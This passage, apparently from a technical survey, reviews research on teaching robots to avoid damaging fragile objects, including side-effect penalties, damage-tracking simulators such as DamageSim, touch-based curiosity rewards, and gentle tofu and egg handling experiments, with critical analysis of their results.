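One objection to all of these methods is that they work only if the agent's model already contains breakage. In the small room, if the vase reward is removed and the tile reward is left, it is as if the robot had no concept of a vase being whole or broken. The penalty for driving over the vase is then only 0.07, the same as for any other first move. The straight route scores 0.23 and the detour 0.06, so the robot breaks the vase. The penalty adds to the straight route's advantage, because the detour has more moves to be penalized. Restoring the vase reward doesn't help if the robot's model predicts that vases survive collisions,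 because the straight route still scores higher, at 0.26 against 0.15.

Turner and colleagues' experiments don't test this case. Their random rewards were defined over complete descriptions of the grid, which already included whether the crate was stuck or the person had been hit. The planning agents had perfect models. The agent without planning learned its auxiliary values during 4,000 episodes of random exploration and 2,000 more in which it still acted at random some of the time. It was free to cause the side effect repeatedly. AUP's designers didn't have to specify which changes were bad, but they still had to supply a world in which those changes were visible, and the agent without planning still had to make them.

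Much the same objection applies to the other methods. Relative reachability can't detect the loss of states that its model doesn't distinguish. Shah and colleagues' inference method must be given the fact that careless people break vases, because otherwise an intact vase is no evidence of care. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so one feature must describe the vase.

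Newer work refines the penalty but still has this dependence. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to control chosen variables of the world and penalises changes to all the others, weighting each by its range so that no single variable dominates. That protects a vase only if "vase intact" is one of the variables. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and tunes λ while the agent runs, with statistical guarantees. Tuning λ helps when the penalty is too strong or too weak, but if the model does not distinguish a whole vase from a broken one, breaking the vase adds no penalty at any λ.

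The objection is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because a side-effect penalty only requires a model that can distinguish a vase from its shards and predict that the change is hard to undo. The agent doesn't need to know that breaking is bad, or even that vases and shards belong to different categories. A general model trained on a lot of video might meet the requirement for vases without any labelled examples of breakage.

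An agent can also be careful without a detailed model of breakage. In Moldovan and Abbeel's framework, a designer can include the risk in the belief β, for instance by giving every unfamiliar object a 10 percent chance of breaking on contact. At δ = 0.98, if the home state includes objects being whole, the robot would then leave unfamiliar objects alone until something lowered that estimate. Agents that ask for help need to model even less, because they only have to notice that a situation is unlike the ones they have asked about and can rely on the mentor for the rest. Under the first approach the robot never learns to handle some objects, and the second takes up a person's time.

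Turner and colleagues suggest a way to build breakage into AUP. A designer could train an agent first to handle vases, then to clean, then to operate equipment, and keep the value functions from each stage as auxiliary rewards for a more ambitious task. The agent would then tend to avoid interfering with vases, messes or machines, without a separate penalty for each. For this to work, the value function for handling vases has to reflect what happens when one breaks, so some vases have to break during the first stage, either in a simulator or in the real world.

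## Simulators that record damage, and what agents learn in them

If a simulator treats a vase as a rigid body that cannot break, throwing it into a cupboard and setting it down gently lead to the same state and the same reward, so an agent cannot learn there that vases break. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) argues that most robot simulators have this problem. Household benchmarks usually count only whether the robot reached the goal, so a policy can get a perfect score even if its behavior would wreck a real kitchen.

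Programmers have put damage into simulators in three main ways. They can give an object a label that switches from whole to broken, model its material so that it cracks, or track a health value that falls when the load is too high. All three methods use programmed rules, whereas learned video simulators generate images of what happens next without such rules.

### Labels for broken objects

AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), marks some objects as breakable. Ai2 added breakable dishes, windows and screens in June 2019. An experimenter can break such an object by command, and it also breaks if a collision exceeds its force threshold, which differs between objects. A glass cup shatters into pieces that the agent can't pick up. A broken laptop has a cracked screen and no longer turns on, though the agent can still open, close and carry it. The damage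 lasts until the scene resets, and experimenters can turn off automatic breaking for a whole type of object.

The programmers' choices about which objects can be damaged, and how, affect what an agent can learn there. Ai2's *actionable properties*, an older table of object types, lists eggs, mugs and vases as always breakable, and bowls, cups and plates as sometimes breakable. Desk lamps never break, so an agent that practised in these rooms could correctly learn that vases break when thrown but wrongly learn that lamps don't. An agent can slice an apple but not bruise it. It can drop or throw an egg but can't crush it, because the command for picking it up involves no grip force.

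Labels make it easy to collect examples of breakage. In *PIGLeT*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) ran scripted activities in AI2-THOR, such as throwing one object at another, and recorded 280,000 steps in which something changed. They trained a world model on these records and combined it with a language model. The combined model takes a list of attributes for one or two objects and an English sentence about the robot's action, and predicts the condition of each object afterwards. It was right about whether the object ended up broken 99.0 percent of the time, but always answering "no change" was right 94.8 percent of the time, because most of the test actions broke nothing.

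This experiment tests only part of prediction. The list of attributes includes the object's materials and whether it is breakable, so the model had to learn which actions break a breakable object, but not which objects are breakable. This seems easy to learn, since the larger versions of T5, a text model that Zellers and colleagues trained on just 500 annotated examples, reached 98 percent. A harder test would remove the breakable label and require the model to infer fragility from the material or the shape.

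### Simulated fracture

A label also leaves out how an object breaks. *SceneAgent* (Hollis, Fan and Yang, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents turn scans and videos of real places into simulated scenes, and some of its examples include ceramic jars that shatter. A script divides the scanned surface of each jar into patches, gives each patch an inner wall 4.5 mm thick, and joins neighbouring patches with bonds. When the stress in the wall exceeds the strength of the material, the bond breaks permanently and the pieces fall as separate bodies. A sheet of parchment is instead made of small elements connected by joints, and it tears where the joints fail. In one run, 49 joints failed one after another as two robot hands tore a piece from a roll. The hands then laid the piece over a bowl of fruit, where it covered 95 percent of the opening.

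The strengths in these models are engineering estimates, because a scan can't measure them. Every jar has a tensile strength of 6 megapascals and a stiffness of 6 gigapascals, so its wall fails after stretching by about 0.1 percent. Real objects of the same kind vary in strength, as Sutanto and colleagues' eggs did. The cracks in a jar can only follow the edges of the patches, so the script determines, before any impact, where the jar can break.

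Videos of real breakage might supply better estimates. SceneAgent can adjust a simulation's physical parameters until the simulation matches a video, and Hollis and colleagues tried this on a synthetic video of a watermelon breaking apart on impact. The match was very close, but they note that other parameter values might reproduce the same motion. They haven't tested the fitted values on other interactions.

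No agent has learned anything from these fractures. Scripts control every example, and most of the jars fall without a robot in the scene, so the work tests none of the four abilities. The shards are physical objects, though, so a future agent could see them, push them around and discover that the jar no longer holds anything.

### Health that falls under load

OopsieVerse presents DamageSim, an add-on that records damage using quantities the simulator already computes, such as contact forces. It doesn't model cracks. Balaji and colleagues point out that fracture simulation needs detailed material properties that robot simulators don't have. They built DamageSim for two simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, and designed 32 household tasks to go with it, called OopsieBench. Most of the tasks have a quick solution that risks damage and a more careful one that avoids it.

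Each object that DamageSim tracks starts with a health of 100 and is destroyed at 0. The robot has a health value too. If an object has several rigid parts, like a cabinet with a drawer, each part has its own health, and the object's health is the lowest of these. Health can only fall during an episode, so the agent can't undo damage.

At each step, DamageSim splits every contact force on a part into a component along the direction in which the part is accelerating and a component across it. It adds up the sizes of the components along the acceleration to get F∥, and the sizes of the components across it to get F⊥. When a glass hits the floor, the floor pushes it in the direction in which its motion is changing, so nearly all of the force goes into F∥. When two fingers squeeze a glass without moving it, their forces go into F⊥. The fingers push in opposite directions, but since DamageSim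 adds up sizes, a 10 N squeeze from each side counts as 20 N. The two sums then give a load and a loss of health:

load = α F∥ + β F⊥

loss = Λ · max(load − E, 0).

The weights α and β set how sensitive the part is to impacts and to steady pressure, respectively. The threshold E is the largest load that does no harm, and Λ is the rate at which health falls when the load exceeds E.

In a hypothetical example, the force on a glass is 12 N along its acceleration and 6 N across it, with α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 10 N and a rate of 2. The load is 12 + 0.5 × 6 = 15 N, which is 5 N over the threshold, so the glass loses 2 × 5 = 10 points in one step and its health drops from 100 to 90. In the imitation experiments, Balaji and colleagues count a trial as safe only if every object stays above 95, so this one contact would make the trial unsafe. If the same contact lasted ten steps, the glass's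 health would fall to 0.

Heat and liquid damage work in much the same way. An object loses health in proportion to how far its temperature is outside a tolerated range, or to how many liquid particles above a tolerated number touch it. The laptop in OopsieVerse tolerates 20 particles and loses 5 points per step for each extra one, so 24 particles destroy it in five steps. Only OmniGibson tracks temperature and liquids, so DamageSim records only mechanical damage in RoboCasa.

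Losing health has no effect on the rest of the simulation. A wineglass with a health of 0 still stands on the shelf in one piece, and the robot can pick it up as before. An optional display tints damaged objects red, but without it the camera images don't change. An agent can therefore learn about the damage only if the experimenter passes on the health values in some form, such as a penalty.

### Where the thresholds come from

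Balaji and colleagues chose the four parameters for each object by hand. These are some of their values for mechanical damage.

| Object | Weight α (along) | Weight β (across) | Threshold E (N) | Rate Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wineglass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Wine bottle | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Vase | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 |
| Plate | 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 |
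| Robot | 0.01 | 1 | 70 | 0.2 |

A load of 15 N does not damage the wineglass, but a load of 16 N takes it from 100 points to 0 in one step. This is realistic for a brittle object, and it gives a learner little warning. At 51 N, the plate loses 10 points per step, so it lasts for ten steps. A real plate is more likely to crack all at once, but the gradual loss gives a learning agent some warning.

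Some of the values look arbitrary. The beer bottle is as delicate as the wineglass, while the wine bottle can take more than three times the load. The published list has no entry for the egg, although picking up an egg is one of the tasks. Balaji and colleagues reply that they want a reasonable proxy for unsafe handling, not an exact model of each material. They add that users can edit every value and that language models could probably supply the parameters later. This is a good answer for accidents that would exceed any sensible threshold, such as knocking a bottle off a shelf, but it is less convincing for gripping, where a difference of a few newtons can decide whether a trial counts as safe.

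### Learning from careful demonstrations

The first set of experiments used imitation learning on five tasks. The robot had to put a cereal box on a shelf next to bottles and a wineglass, pour water near a laptop, add a log to a lit fireplace, wipe a counter, and pick up an egg. People controlled the simulated robot remotely to record 60 or 90 demonstrations per task. In half of the demonstrations, the operators saw live health bars for the objects, and in the other half they saw only the video. The bars help most when something breaks out of view, such as when a wine bottle falls behind the furniture.

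Balaji and colleagues then trained five policies on different selections of the demonstrations. The first learned from all of them, the second only from those with health bars, and the third only from those without. The fourth learned only from episodes in which no object's health fell below 95. For the fifth, they kept every episode but cut the moments that led to an object losing more than 5 points of health within the next eight steps. They ran each policy 30 times per task.

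In the counter task, the policy trained on all the demonstrations completed every trial, which would earn full marks on a standard benchmark, but only 35 percent of its trials were safe. The robot damages itself in this task by pressing too hard against the counter. Across the five tasks, the policies trained on health-bar demonstrations or on filtered data completed many more trials safely, with only slightly lower overall completion rates. In the shelf task, the policy trained on filtered episodes more often pushed the cereal box towards a paper bag, while the policy trained without health bars kept pushing it towards the fragile objects.

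These experiments test avoidance in a limited form, because the policies never received a damage signal. The health values only determined which demonstrations the policies copied, so the policies learned to move like people who had been careful. Filtering by health is still useful because it requires no human judgement and could remove unsafe demonstrations from large simulated collections.

The experiments don't test transfer to unfamiliar objects, and the policies aren't well suited to it. The policies receive images that label each pixel with a number for its object type, instead of ordinary camera images, and they learn during training how each number should affect their movements. A light bulb would have a number that the policy had never trained on, and the images wouldn't show that the bulb is made of thin glass, so the policy couldn't apply what it had learned from the wineglass.

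### Learning from a damage penalty

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the agent does receive a damage signal. Its reward at each step is the task reward minus a weight w times the health that objects lose. Balaji and colleagues tried this on three tasks and measured how often the agent finished a task without damage.

| Task | Starting point | Safe completion without the penalty | Safe completion with the penalty |
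|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf | Policy trained on demonstrations | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water | Policy trained on demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
| Put down a plate | No earlier training | almost 0% | over 80% |

The plate task shows most clearly why the penalty is needed. The robot starts with the plate in its gripper above the counter, and the task reward increases as the plate gets closer to its target. An agent trained on this reward alone learned to drop the plate, because that was the fastest way to lower it. With the penalty added, the agent learned to put the plate down gently, without any demonstrations.

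In the cup-of-water task, the agent began by imitating 50 demonstrations, half of them unsafe. It then completed the task every time, but safely in only a fifth of trials. After 30,000 steps of practice with the penalty, every trial was safe.

The cereal box result is weaker. Balaji and colleagues left the original policy unchanged and trained a second network to choose the random noise from which the policy generates its movements. The two rates correspond to 4 safe trials out of 30 before this training and 10 out of 30 after it. The other 20 trials after training either failed or damaged something. A gap that large between the two rates would arise by chance about one time in eight.

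All three tasks test whether an agent can learn to avoid damage it has been penalised for, but success doesn't show that the agent knows which things are fragile. The plate agent observes only the positions of the gripper and the plate. The cup agent observes the position and orientation of the gripper and the cup, but nothing about the electronics that the water could ruin. Either agent could succeed by learning one safe movement for one scene.

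DamageSim would make it easy to run the sharper test, which pairs fragile objects with tough ones. An experimenter could colour half the wineglasses red, give them a higher damage threshold than the clear ones, and check whether the agent was gentle only with the clear ones.

The agents also didn't need to detect damage or discover that it was possible, because DamageSim calculates the loss and includes it in the reward as soon as it happens. A robot that cracks a glass in a real kitchen has to notice the crack by sight, sound or touch, and someone has to have decided that cracks matter.

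OopsieVerse can also limit damage instead of penalizing it. The agent then earns as much task reward as it can while keeping its expected total damage within a budget. If the budget is an average across episodes, it protects individual objects poorly. Leaving discounting aside, a policy that destroys a wineglass in one episode out of ten and does no other harm averages 10 points of damage per episode, which meets a budget of 10.

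### When a penalty stops the agent from touching anything

Penalties for damage can also backfire, as Ikemura, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Gentle Manipulation of Deformable and Fragile Objects*, found with tofu. Their simulator represents a piece of tofu as thousands of small particles and calculates the stress at each one, which measures how strongly the material there is being pushed or pulled out of shape. At each step the agent pays a penalty of

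0.00005 × (0.8s + 0.2m)² / 6000,

where m is the average stress over all the particles and s is the median stress among the most stressed tenth, both in pascals. The average alone would miss a hard pinch at one corner, and the maximum alone jumps around too much from one moment to the next. When the combined stress is 6,000 pascals, the penalty is 0.3, as large as the highest reward for getting close to the tofu. At 12,000 pascals it is 1.2.

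An agent trained without the penalty lifted a cylinder of tofu in 90 percent of simulated trials, but it often squeezed hard enough to damage the tofu. When Ikemura and colleagues added the penalty and changed nothing else, success dropped to zero. Lifting tofu always involves some stress, and the agent learned to avoid it by not touching the tofu. *RLVP* reported the same kind of failure in agents trained on a penalty alone, but Ikemura's agent was also rewarded for the task.

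Adding twenty human demonstrations to the penalty fixed the problem. The agent then succeeded in 97 percent of trials, and peak stress was 46 percent lower than with neither. The demonstrations alone gave a similar success rate, but peak stress was about a third higher than when the penalty was included, even though the operators had tried to be gentle. Practising first on a rigid block of the same shape also brought success with the penalty back up to 90 percent.

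DamageSim's penalty didn't have this effect on the plate agent, probably in part because of the damage thresholds. A plate can take 50 N before it loses any health, so the agent can handle it carefully without penalty, whereas the tofu agent is penalized for every touch. The plate agent also starts with the plate in its gripper, so it can't avoid contact.

Ikemura and colleagues then moved their policies to a real arm. To measure how hard the arm squeezed, they had it lift a foam block holding 21 grams of water and weighed the block before and after. The policy trained without the penalty squeezed out 42 percent of the water, compared with 10 percent for the policy trained with the penalty and demonstrations. Both policies lifted the block in all ten trials. The team also tested real tofu, but didn't repeat those trials, to avoid wasting food.

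### A robot model that never trained on the penalty

Balaji and colleagues also tested GR00T, Nvidia's vision-language-action model, as released. They counted a trial as safe only if the robot finished the task and DamageSim recorded no damage, which is stricter than the limit of 95 in the imitation experiments.

| Task | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% |
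| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% |
| Pick up a scrubbing brush | 28% | 8% |
| Attach a camera to a tripod | 8% | 4% |
| Open a cabinet door | 92% | 32% |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% |
| Move an object from the counter to the microwave | 20% | 20% |

On average, GR00T completed 60 percent of its trials, and 11 percent of all its trials safely. On the last four tasks, a second model, π0, completed only 17.5 percent of its trials, none of them safely. Balaji and colleagues describe 30 trials per task, but GR00T's percentages are all multiples of four, which would fit 25 trials per task. If there were 25, GR00T opened the microwave door 23 times, only one of those times without damage.

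This is the OopsieVerse experiment that comes closest to testing whether an agent spares objects without having been penalised for damaging them, because GR00T had no training with DamageSim. GR00T clearly did badly, but this may be because it has no tendency to protect what it handles, or because it cannot control its force well enough to do so. Pairing tough and fragile objects would also help distinguish these explanations.

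The size of the gap also depends on the hand-set thresholds. Much of the possible damage in the door, stove and microwave tasks is strain on the appliance or the robot. The robot loses 0.2 points for every newton above 70 N, so a single step with a steady load of 71 N would make a trial unsafe. But most of the damage was worse than that. Health averaged about 34 in the microwave door trials and 8 in the burning wood trials. Balaji and colleagues give no results for people attempting the same eight tasks, so it is hard to know how many of the trials a careful operator could have completed without damage.

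The safe completion rate doesn't distinguish a robot that fails harmlessly from one that does damage while failing, so it helps to report the damage in failed trials separately. When GR00T had to move an object into the microwave, it failed 80 percent of the trials. Every trial it completed was safe, but health averaged only 29 over all the trials, so it must have done a lot of damage in the ones it failed.

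### From the simulator to a real arm

The last experiment used a real Franka Panda arm on two tasks, shelving the cereal box and pouring water. Balaji and colleagues compared two imitation policies trained in simulation. One had learned only from episodes in which health stayed high, and the other from demonstrations recorded without health bars. On their project page, the researchers describe the second policy as trained on all the demonstrations. Each policy had ten trials per task.

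| Training data | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes filtered by health | 75% | 65% | 15% |
| No health information | 70% | 5% | 75% |

With 20 trials per policy, 15 percent means three unsafe trials and 75 percent means fifteen. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But three unsafe trials out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 38 percent, and even 3 percent would be too high for a robot that pours water near someone's laptop every day.

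The test shows that avoidance learned from simulated health values can survive sim-to-real transfer. It doesn't show transfer to new kinds of objects, because the tasks were the same as in training, and the policies received the objects' positions directly instead of finding them with a camera. The result also doesn't depend much on whether DamageSim's thresholds are right. Real objects have no health value, so the experimenters judged the trials by eye, looking for toppled bottles, spills on the laptop and other visible accidents. They could have missed less visible damage, such as a hairline crack in a glass.

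## Experiments in which agents explore by touch

In OopsieVerse, an agent learned to put a plate down gently, but the simulator calculated the damage and penalised the agent immediately. An agent might also discover fragility for itself, by touching things and observing the results. What it discovers depends on what makes it explore. Researchers often add an intrinsic reward, which comes from the agent's own experience instead of the task. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts these rewards into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on error, uncertainty or progress in the agent's predictions, entropy rewards are higher in situations that the agent has rarely visited, and competence rewards depend on how the agent's choices relate to their outcomes. None of these rewards distinguishes harmful effects from harmless ones.

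### Rewards for new effects

In *Learning Affordance Landscapes for Interaction Exploration in 3D Environments*, Nagarajan and Grauman (2020) trained agents to try out interactions with objects in AI2-THOR's simulated kitchens. An agent could take, put down, open, close, switch on, switch off or slice whatever was in the centre of its view. It earned 1 point the first time each interaction with an object succeeded, and nothing for repeating it. In five kitchens it had never seen, the agent carried out 22 percent of the possible interactions. The best competing agent, which sought out new objects and then cycled through every action, carried out 17 percent. A curiosity agent, rewarded for reaching states it predicted badly, carried out 10 percent, no better than acting at random.

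Slicing is the only one of the seven interactions that does lasting harm, and it earned the same reward as opening a fridge. The agents had to find and pick up a knife first, so they all carried out less than 1 percent of the possible slicing and had almost no experience of damage. AI2-THOR also has breakable objects, but these agents had no command for breaking or throwing them. If they had a "break" command, they would earn an extra point for breaking each mug. A broken laptop no longer turns on, so the highest-scoring agent would break each object only after using it in every other way. Nagarajan and Grauman warn that agents built to "interact with everything" may damage their surroundings.

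A reward for prediction error could favour breakage even more. An egg lying on a counter is easy to predict, so the agent gets no reward for it. A smashed egg scatters differently each time, so the agent's predictions stay poor and it keeps getting rewarded. Researchers can reduce this problem by training several models and rewarding the agent where their predictions differ. That reward fades as the models train on more broken eggs and their predictions become more alike, so some eggs still have to break before it fades.

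Agents that earn more intrinsic reward also don't necessarily learn more. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) built a simple environment in which agents that maximise several standard intrinsic rewards gather less useful information than they could. The same problem may arise with eggs. An agent could smash a hundred of them, be rewarded for a large prediction error each time, and still learn very little about how hard it can safely press.

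Tests of exploration can also miss fragility. *EXCALIBUR* (Zhu, Kapoor and colleagues) gave agents 2,500 steps to explore a simulated house, using an arm that could grip with different forces. The agents then answered 20 questions about the house, which covered colour, material, position, size and weight, but not whether anything would break. They explored poorly even after training with popular exploration rewards. People explored well but had trouble remembering what they had found.

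Agents touch objects far more often when their curiosity reward is based on touch. In *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026) trained several models to predict the next readings of a simulated gripper's touch sensors, and rewarded the agent where the models' predictions disagreed. The agent learned to approach, grasp and lift an object without any task reward, while agents without curiosity about touch rarely made contact. In a scene with four objects, the agent with touch curiosity almost always grasped the same one, so it had little chance to compare how different objects respond.

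*ContactExplorer* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot hand for touching an object in new ways. After a finger has touched a region n times, the next contact there has a weight of 1/√(n + 1), so the first counts fully and the fourth counts half. Once the finger registers contact, pressing harder doesn't change this bonus, so the bonus gives the hand no reason to be gentle. Iten and colleagues' reward also encourages contact without limiting force, as they acknowledge, and they didn't test fragile objects.

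### A penalty for sudden force

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already set out the difficulty clearly. An agent has to touch objects to learn about them, but a penalty for rough contact can stop it from touching anything. They defined impact as the rise in sensed force from one time step to the next:

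m_t = max(0, f_{t+1} − f_t)

Here f_t is the force at step t. A robot that builds up to a 20 N push over several seconds makes only small impacts, while a robot that reaches 20 N in a fraction of a second makes a large one. At each step, the agent receives a penalty that adds up the impacts m_i at its fingertips:

penalty = −Σ (1 − a(m_i)) · m_i

a(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(λ₁(m − λ₂)))

The function a gives the acceptability of an impact. It is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 for a light touch towards 0 for a hard blow. The constant λ₂ sets the impact at which acceptability is one half, and λ₁ sets how steeply the curve falls. Huang and colleagues set both to 2, so the penalty is 0.12 for an impact of 1 N, 1 for 2 N and almost 5 for 5 N. They write that, ideally, the curve would reflect the probability of damage and the agent could learn it from actual damage. They had too little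 data on damage, so they chose the curve by hand.

The agent controlled a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 20 motors that move the joints by pulling on tendons. It received the positions and speeds of the joints and readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, but no camera images. It earned a reward of 1 for pressing a block with more than 5 N of force.

The penalty can stop an agent from learning this task. A rough calculation, which assumes that one fingertip does the pressing and ignores discounting, shows why. Going from 0 to 5 N in a single step gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 5, for a total of −4. Increasing the force by 1 N per step brings a total penalty of only 0.6, which leaves 0.4. Staying away from the block gives 0. Gentle pressing is therefore better than staying away, but an agent that begins with random movements hits the block many times before it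 happens to press gently. By then it has learned to keep away, so it no longer gets the experience that would correct the mistake.

An avoidant agent does no damage, but its safe completion rate is zero. It has correctly learned that blows are harmful, but it treats all contact as harmful, including light contact that would be useful.

### Curiosity about the penalty

Huang and colleagues tried to offset the impact penalty with a reward for surprise. Five neural networks learn to predict the result of an action, and the agent gets a larger reward when they gave the actual result a low probability. The researchers compared dynamics-based curiosity, in which the networks predict the next joint positions, joint speeds and touch readings, with penalty-based curiosity, in which they predict only the impact penalty.

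Penalty-based curiosity could easily encourage violence, because an unusually hard blow might also be very surprising. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues mix the surprise with the penalty. Whenever there is a penalty, the two together add up to

a′ · surprise + (1 − a′) · penalty

where a′ is a second sigmoid, which falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the penalty grows. They tried several midpoints for this curve. With the midpoint at a penalty of 2, a′ is about 0.98 after a 1 N touch, so the agent keeps nearly all of the reward for surprise and pays almost none of the penalty. After a 5 N blow, a′ is about 0.003 and the agent pays almost the full penalty. Their reasoning is that the agent needs to learn the details of light contact, whereas for a hard blow it only needs to know that the penalty is high.

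The agent gets no bonus when the penalty is zero, so it can't earn one by waving its fingers in the air. Moving the midpoint to a higher penalty makes the task easier to learn but increases average impacts. Huang and colleagues compare the method to risky play, through which children learn their physical limits.

### What the hand learned

In the first simulated experiment, the agents explored without a task. With dynamics-based curiosity and no penalty, the maximum impact per trial was 5 to 15 N. With the penalty, it was 0 to 5 N for both kinds of curiosity. However, the agent with dynamics-based curiosity mostly moved its hand into unusual positions and touched the block little, while the agent with penalty-based curiosity touched it more, and gently.

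Huang and colleagues then added the pressing task and a version with a "fragile" block. Any impact above 3 N counted as breaking the fragile block and ended the trial with a reward of −0.5, while pressing it successfully earned a reward of 5. They trained each kind of agent for 500,000 steps with each of five random seeds.

| Reward | Ordinary block | Fragile block |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | Learned quickly, with large impacts | Broke the block a few times, then avoided contact |
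| Task and penalty | Avoided contact | Did better than with the task reward alone |
| Task, penalty and dynamics-based curiosity | Avoided contact | Learned more slowly than with penalty-based curiosity |
| Task, penalty and penalty-based curiosity | Learned as quickly as without the penalty, with small impacts | Learned fastest |

Only the agent with penalty-based curiosity learned both tasks effectively. The most interesting result is that agents avoided the fragile block even though their only penalty for rough contact was the small loss when it broke. An attempt is worth making if it succeeds more than one time in eleven, since one reward of 5 offsets ten losses of 0.5. The agents stopped trying anyway, because their early attempts almost always failed. In theoretical work on exploration, Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian agent also gave up on an action after enough failures, which seemed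 sensible for a robot handling eggs. Giving up was a mistake here because a gentle press would have worked.

The task reward also gave these agents no guidance on how to improve. A 4 N blow and a 15 N blow both broke the block and lowered the reward by 0.5, while a 2 N tap added nothing. The impact penalty does provide guidance, because it is smaller for softer blows. This probably partly explains why the penalty helped with the fragile block after preventing learning on the ordinary one. The rest may be due to the reward for success, which was 5 with the fragile block and only 1 with the ordinary one, so the same penalty was a weaker deterrent with the fragile block. Huang and colleagues changed the fragility and the reward together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

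They repeated both tasks on a real Shadow hand with a foam block, using 25,000 training steps and three seeds. On the ordinary task, only the agents with the task reward alone and those with penalty-based curiosity learned to press the block, and the latter made smaller impacts. Penalty-based curiosity was also the most consistent on the fragile task. The foam didn't actually break. Breakage was still a programmed rule, which ended a trial when the sensors recorded an impact above 3 N.

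These results show that a penalty can make exploration gentler, but they don't show that exploration is safe from the start. An impact near the top of the 0 to 5 N range would still have broken the fragile block. The agents also needed some impacts before their networks could predict the penalty, and the curiosity reward began only after 20,000 steps in simulation and 8,000 on the real hand.

### Other ways to prevent avoidance

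Later work has found other ways to penalise force without stopping contact. One is to leave light contact unpenalised. *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes an assembly method called FORGE, which gives the policy a maximum contact force as an input and penalises the agent only for exceeding it. DamageSim's thresholds do much the same. A FORGE policy can press harder or softer depending on the limit, but someone still has to supply the right limit for each object.

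Another approach is to add the penalty later. *HydroShear* (2026) introduces a contact penalty while fine-tuning a policy for fitting a peg into a socket, and reduces it when the peg is centred so that it doesn't discourage the contact that the task requires. In a drawer task, it also penalises the robot for gripping too hard before anything disturbs its grip. This teaches the robot to tighten its grip when something disturbs it, instead of squeezing as hard as possible throughout.

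In Ikemura and colleagues' tofu experiments, the stress penalty's effect depended on the task. The penalty alone stopped the agent from lifting tofu at all, but it reduced success at pushing tofu across a table only from 83 to 72 percent. Pushing puts much less stress on the tofu, and the penalty grows with the square of the stress. Judging by the peak stresses without the penalty, the penalty for pushing is roughly a fifteenth of the penalty for lifting. But this weaker penalty did not make the agent push more gently, as the peak stress was no lower than without it.

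Ikemura and colleagues overcame the avoidance by giving the agent human demonstrations or by having it practice on a rigid block before the soft tofu. A rigid block is adequate early in training because the agent first has to learn to reach the object, and rigid objects are much faster to simulate than soft ones. When training on soft tofu, they also varied its stiffness by a factor of two so that the policy wouldn't depend on one exact value.

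They report that their method reduced stress by 36.5 percent overall compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, though the results varied between tasks. The table shows the average peak stress in kilopascals, excluding failed trials.

| Task | Ordinary training | Penalty and demonstrations | Penalty, demonstrations and rigid practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cylinder | 32.9 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
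| Push a cylinder | 7.8 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Lift a cube | 20.0 | 12.8 | 15.1 |
| Push a cube | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

Rigid practice made the final policy less gentle in three of the four tasks. The agent may have learned to handle the block firmly because no force could harm it, and then kept some of that firmness when it moved on to the tofu. The real robot showed the same pattern. In the wet foam test, the policy with rigid practice squeezed out 22 percent of the water, compared with 10 percent for the policy without it. A policy that only imitated the demonstrations was just as gentle, but it lifted the foam in only four of ten trials.

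Water loss is a good measure of how hard the robot squeezed the foam, but it doesn't measure damage, because foam springs back. Ikemura and colleagues judged the real tofu only by eye. The policy had no touch sensors and worked from a depth camera's view of the object, so whatever it had learned about stress had to come from the simulator. They point out that it lifted the foam gently because foam and tofu have similar physical properties.

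### Learning to avoid force and learning that an object breaks

An agent can learn that sudden force is penalised without learning that anything is fragile. Suppose a fingertip presses a raw egg against a table and raises the force steadily to 45 N over ten seconds, which is enough to crack an average egg on its side. Huang and colleagues' hand updates its actions 20 times a second, so the force rises by about 0.23 N per step. Their penalty for the whole squeeze is about 1.3, roughly a quarter of the penalty for a sudden 5 N press. The crack adds nothing to the penalty, because the force drops when the shell breaks and a drop counts as zero impact. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that impact is only one aspect of gentleness and suggest penalising total force too. That would discourage squeezing a stone as much as squeezing an egg.

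The fragile-block agents experienced something like breakage, because the trial ended at 3 N. But each agent trained with only one kind of block, so it never had to tell a fragile block from an ordinary one. Even if the experimenters had mixed the two at random, an agent couldn't have told them apart safely, because it had no camera and the breaking rule didn't change how a block felt below 3 N. Its best policy would then have been to press every block gently.

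Better or more touch sensors won't necessarily solve this. Liu and colleagues criticise Huang's measure of gentleness as too coarse for a hand with many fingers, because it doesn't show where on the object each contact happens. Knowing the location would help a robot notice that it is pinching a corner, but it may not reveal that an egg is fragile, because an intact egg feels stiff wherever the robot touches it.

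In *MIM-VLA*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2026) tested how well gentle handling carries over to new objects. In place of a force sensor, a network reads the recent current, position and speed of the gripper's motor. A policy learns from demonstrations to stop closing the gripper as soon as it can hold the object. On a paper cup and a toy football that the policy had never handled, its grip reduced the object's visible area by 12.5 percent on average, compared with 28 percent for a policy without the motor readings.

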